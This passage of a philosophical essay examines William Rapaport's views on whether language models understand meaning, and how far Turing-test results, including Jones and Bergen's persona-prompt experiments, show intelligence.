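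Rapaport also answers that the octopus is limited by what it has access to. If it could see the islands as well as read the messages, it might learn what the words referred to. Bender and Koller largely agree, since they allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training included the right kind of data about the world. Rapaport repeats his point that such data would become more symbols once inside the system.

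This is the better answer, but it accepts that the original octopus doesn't understand English. Rapaport makes a similar point about a project that uses language models to communicate with sperm whales, which seem to talk to one another in patterns of clicks. A model trained on enough clicks might produce sequences that a whale found convincing, but Rapaport says it wouldn't understand them, partly because it would have no internal representatives of the things that interest whales.

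### Which symbols language models lack

Searle's argument implies that language models, as purely syntactic programs, cannot have the semantics that cognition requires. Rapaport still rejects the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, but he thinks current models lack full understanding. In his view, the right kind of syntax would be enough, and current models have only some of it.

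Language models have the relations between words that distributional semantics describes. "Coffee" and "tea" have related meanings, and both often occur near "cup" and "drink". But "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts, even though they are opposites. A word's full conceptual role includes the inferences people draw with it, such as that hot coffee can burn someone and will cool if left on the table. Rapaport thinks that models lack a full conceptual role for their words and may need older AI techniques, based on logic and explicit knowledge, to acquire it.

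Rapaport also thinks current models lack internal representatives of things in the world. He says they have, at most, symbols for words and phrases, but no symbols for the things those words name and none that link the words to the things. His group's model of Helen Keller has all three kinds.

Like Rapaport, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, but they judge language models more favourably. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that the relations among a model's internal states probably already capture important parts of meaning, even if the model's words don't refer to anything. Rapaport doesn't think conceptual role is enough without internal representatives.

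In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), Anders Søgaard goes further and argues that a system could probably learn even what words refer to from text alone. The patterns in how people use words reflect the structure of the world, so a system might match the two structures without anyone pointing at objects. This would strengthen the reply that a large enough network rules out swaps such as "hot" for "cold". But even if someone could match a model's words to the world, the model itself may not have done so.

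In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take an approach closer to externalism. They argue that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so, for example through training. They think that some models trained only on text could meet this condition, and that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

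### Evidence from inside the models

Language models have no labelled nodes like those in the Keller model, but Rapaport can't conclude from this that they lack internal representatives, because in 2012 he allowed that a computer's internal language might be an artificial neural network. A pattern of activity in the network could then be a symbol. Whether a language model has representatives would then be an empirical question about whether it has and uses internal states that track things.

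In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. From the model's internal activity they could work out which pieces were on which squares, although nobody had shown it a board. When they altered the activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves legal in that position.

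Rapaport wrote in 2026 that even if language models form models of the world in some way, it isn't clear that they use them. The Othello model clearly used its representation of the board. But an Othello board has only 64 squares and a few exact rules, so the experiment is better evidence that training on text alone can produce such representations than that large models have them for everyday things.

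Evidence about ordinary words is more mixed. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is and how strongly people associate it with sight or with hand movements. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the senses, less close on sensory features, and least close on features involving movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

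These results fit both Harnad's emphasis on action and Rapaport's expectation that adding sensory data would help. But they are indirect evidence, because a model could give humanlike ratings without having anything Rapaport would count as a representative.

Rapaport's description of models as having symbols only for words fits text-only systems best. Many current models also take in images, which they convert into lists of numbers and process together with the numbers for words. This resembles the single set in which Rapaport puts words and internal representatives. In 2025 he allowed that models linked to vision programs could begin to attach meaning to their words. Harnad would object that such a model has only seen pictures of coffee cups and has never had to pick one up. Rapaport isn't committed to requiring that a model handle objects, so if he denies that these models understand, he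 must rely mainly on the other abilities he thinks they lack.

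## The Turing test as a standard, and his verdict on language models

Rapaport lists these other abilities in his account of the Turing test. He has long defended the test but has changed his view of what a machine shows by passing it.

### The imitation game

Turing based the test on a parlour game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman without seeing them and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. In 1950 Turing proposed giving the man's part to a computer and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He meant this question to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

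Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. He also predicted that by then "the use of words and general educated opinion will have altered so much" that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, separated the two changes Turing had predicted, one in the use of words and the other in educated opinion. The use of a word can change through metaphor, as when people say that a missile flies even if it is really falling. Educated opinion changes when people learn something, such as that flapping isn't essential to flight. Rapaport expected opinion about thinking to change in this way too, once people saw that syntax is enough for thinking.

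### From the judge's authority to the judge's reaction

In the same paper, Rapaport used the test against Searle. The person in the Chinese Room denies understanding Chinese, while the native speaker outside is convinced that someone in there does. Rapaport argued that the native speaker's point of view takes priority. He compared the native speaker to the Munchkins in *The Wizard of Oz*, who conclude that Dorothy is a witch because she has killed a witch and has white in her dress. Dorothy is sure she isn't, but the Munchkins are the experts on what counts as a witch in their country, just as native speakers are the experts on what counts as understanding Chinese.

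Searle stipulated that the answers were perfect and asked whether understanding requires anything more. Knowing Chinese doesn't help anyone answer that question, though it does let a native speaker expose someone who overestimates their own Chinese. The Munchkins may also be a bad example for Rapaport's purpose, because being a witch by their standards may just mean being treated as one.

In 2000 Rapaport thought that no computer had passed a Turing test and that none would soon. He believed a machine would need abilities to pass that Searle had left out of the Chinese Room's program, such as memory and planning. "In short," he wrote, "it must have a mind." If so, passing would be good evidence of thinking.

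Language models have put the Turing test in doubt as a standard for thinking. In January 2025 Rapaport presented the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and these models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning.

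A year later, Rapaport wrote that the test "was never about what Intelligence is" but about how people would react to a computer that seemed intelligent. This fits Turing's dismissal of the original question, but it gives the judge a smaller role than Rapaport did in 2000, when the judge's opinion settled whether the room understood Chinese. In the later account, that opinion mainly reveals something about the judge. One of Rapaport's examples is a conversation in which a user pretended to be Hamlet while talking to ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The program repeated an earlier remark at a moment when it happened to suggest a new idea about the play, and the user was impressed, although the insight was the user's own.

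### Credulous and incredulous judges

Rapaport deals with the three claims by arguing that there are many Turing tests, not one, and that the result depends on who judges. A credulous judge is an ordinary person having a friendly chat who takes fluent replies at face value. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for the features of intelligence and notices which ones are missing. Even when no human competes against the machine, the credulous judge imagines an ordinary person for comparison, and the incredulous judge imagines an ideally intelligent one.

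People can act as judges in a Turing test without realising it. Someone who accepts the AI-written summary above Google's search results as they would an answer from a knowledgeable person has in effect judged that the machine passes. Rapaport concludes that language models have passed with the general public but not, so far, with most expert judges.

Turing said in 1952 that members of the jury "should not be expert about machines". Rapaport replies that the experts he wants on the jury are experts on intelligence, not computers. This is a fair distinction, but such an expert has to decide what intelligence consists of before checking for it, and Turing hoped to avoid that question.

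### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known recent version of the test. They reported it in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and then in a journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, knowing that one was a machine, and then decided which was the human. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

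Some of the language models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
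| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance, or 50%. Turing's prediction set a lower threshold, with interrogators wrong only 30% of the time. Overall, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that threshold even without the persona.

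If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and taken it as a sign of humanity. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their choices concerned style, such as a typo. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, though few did either.

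These interrogators don't fully fit either of Rapaport's categories. They knew that a machine was present and were trying to identify it, so they were hardly accepting everything they were told. But few of them checked for the abilities that an expert on intelligence would look for. The experiment shows that ordinary suspicion isn't enough to detect these models in a short chat, though it didn't test how an incredulous judge would do.

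Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticised the preprint's design. The typical conversation had only about eight messages. Participants switched between judging and being judged, which could confuse them, and they earned no bonus for a correct answer. Judges mistook ELIZA for the human about a quarter of the time. In their own experiment, Rahimov and colleagues gave each participant a single role and a short quiz on the instructions, and they paid both the judge and the human witness extra if the judge was right. They found that a language model could pass a simple test, a two-minute chat with one partner, but failed this stricter one.

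Jones and Bergen later ran a fifteen-minute version of the test to address the complaint about length, and the typical conversation had 22 messages. Dolan (2026) reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, again with persona prompts. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. Short conversations therefore don't explain the whole result, although the other criticisms of the original design still have some merit.

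The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the best results depended on coaching the model to play a character. He thinks such systems exploit people's tendency to see intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) calls the common complaint that the test rewards fooling people unfair to Turing, and traces the complaint largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator, who reinterpreted the test. Whatever Turing intended, Marcus's criticism applies to the persona experiment because a person supplied much of the strategy for seeming human.

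### Why only the output counts

Rapaport holds that a judge should respond only to what the machine produces. People don't examine one another's neurons before deciding that someone is intelligent, and Turing was willing to allow any engineering technique inside the machine. Rapaport compares the common criticism that a language model merely predicts the next word to answering "firing neurons" when someone asks what he is doing, which would be true even though he was also writing an essay.

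The comparison shows that a correct low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a more interesting one. But it leaves open which other description fits a language model, since neurons also fire when a person recites a sentence in a language they don't know.

An interrogator can find out more by asking the machine to explain itself. Turing imagined one asking why a sonnet mentions a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replying that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow similarly asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, and it answered that the subject, Vera, had a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how anyone could know that this was the real explanation and not more statistical parroting. He cites evidence that models' explanations are unreliable, but notes that people also invent reasons for what they do, so a false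 explanation doesn't prove a lack of intelligence.

### The eighteen requirements

Rapaport's January 2026 essay lists eighteen things an incredulous judge should look for. They fall roughly into six groups.

| Group | What a system needs to do | His assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Follow connected discourse, cope with errors and misunderstandings, ask questions, understand users' plans | Largely met, though he doubts that the questions come from curiosity |
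| Agency | Make its own plans, act without a prompt, make decisions in pursuit of goals | Not met |
| Reasoning and memory | Draw inferences, revise beliefs, remember, monitor its own output, understand cause and uncertainty | Some apparent inference and revision, possibly some memory, no real monitoring |
| Truth and bias | Care about truth, separate fact from fiction, notice and overcome biases from training | Not met |
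| Knowledge | Have background knowledge organised as a model of the world | Models can answer many questions, but not clearly by using such a model |
| Learning and social life | Learn from experience, model the user's beliefs, take part in a social setting | Mostly not met |

Rapaport doesn't require a system to have every feature he lists, or to have any of them to the highest degree. He concludes that current language models lack many of the features intelligence requires, even though they have passed the Turing test with credulous judges. He presents the gaps as research goals, not permanent limits, and warns that models improve almost daily and may already do some of what he says they cannot.

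Some of the evidence behind the list was already old. Rapaport quotes a remark from 2023 to support the claim that models can't tell whether a plan is working. He also quotes a statement from that year that ChatGPT has no memory of past conversations, although elsewhere in the list he allows that some models may now remember them.

Rapaport's verdict on the agency of language models is the one that needs the most revision as of late 2026. He calls the models "reactive only", but agents built on them now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They divide the work into steps, run the code, read the error messages and change the plan when something fails. They show much less initiative than planning, because people still set most of the goals.

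The other groups have changed less evenly. Models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had not proved, which is hard to dismiss as only apparent inference. Many products reuse information from earlier conversations, but the underlying network usually stays fixed after training, so Rapaport's complaint about learning is still partly right. His complaint about truth remains the most accurate, because models still make false statements as fluently as true ones.

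Rapaport also wrote that there was no evidence that models can form a picture of a user's beliefs. The Turing test experiment gives a little evidence that they can, since a machine that passes has to match what the interrogator expects of a person. But the models did much worse without the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps not as good at working out how to.

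### Whether the inside matters after all

Rapaport's list seems to conflict with his view that only output counts. He grants that language models appear to make inferences and revise their beliefs, but objects that they don't use a reasoning module or a belief-revision module to do it. A judge who sees only the output can't tell whether a system has either module.

Rapaport holds that internal processing matters only when the output falls short. Turing called dull mechanical processing "donkey work", and Rapaport accepts that it would be enough if a model could meet every requirement that way. On this reading, he calls for modules because he thinks their absence explains why models fail. He says that a system without a reasoning module can infer a falsehood as easily as a truth, and cites a 2024 study by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who found that models trained on statements of the form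 "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A. Adding logic-based components might fix such errors. If models stopped making these errors without such components, he would have no reason to insist on adding them.

A conversation can test reasoning, because failures show up in the output, but it can't test everything Rapaport wants from a system. He wants its questions to come from real curiosity, and he wants it to have a store of true statements about the world, not just the ability to predict sentences that look like knowledge. He could still object that a system lacked either of these even if its output were faultless. His theory of understanding makes this objection hard to avoid, because the theory requires internal representatives of things in the world, and a conversation gives only indirect evidence of those. A judge's response to output may be enough to decide how people will treat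 a machine, but by his own theory it can't always settle whether the machine understands.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever draw the opposite conclusion about current models. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that advanced language models have beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. Like Rapaport, they reject the argument that a model can't think because it only predicts words. They start from what models observably do, such as answering questions. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, and knowing something involves believing it. They follow connections like these until they have attributed a whole mind to the model. When critics name something that models supposedly lack, Cappelen and Dever reply that models have it or that thinking doesn't require it, often because some people lack it too.

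Cappelen and Dever's reply is strong against the demand that output which is already good enough must also have some special ingredient behind it. If Rapaport judges people only by what they say and do, he would have trouble explaining why a useful question must come from curiosity. But their argument depends on describing the model as answering in the same sense as a person does. Rapaport can say that a system's answers are a weaker reason to infer knowledge if it makes up facts as readily as it reports them. Cappelen and Dever point out that people make mistakes too. The disagreement depends partly on how often models fail and whether their mistakes resemble human ones, so better models would strengthen Cappelen and Dever's side.

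### Trusting fluent output

Rapaport thinks people have to decide how to deal with language models whether or not the models are intelligent. He worries mainly that people will trust a system's answers because its fluent language makes it seem intelligent. Better models could make this worse, because more people will accept them despite their flaws. He recommends leaning towards disbelief, and he considers it more important to read all output critically than to know whether a person or a machine wrote it.

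The last part of that advice goes too far. Readers reasonably trust some sources more than others, and knowing that a machine wrote something helps them see which mistakes to look for. Still, the Turing test results suggest that readers often won't know whether a machine wrote what they are reading. Jones told UC San Diego that people should be much less confident that a stranger they meet online is human.

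Rapaport accepts that trust could grow for good reasons, as it did with Wikipedia once knowledgeable readers had checked its articles and found them mostly sound. Checking matters, as he found when he searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier. The AI overview described Grier as an actor, comedian and associate professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he looked further and found that the actor and the professor were different people with the same name.
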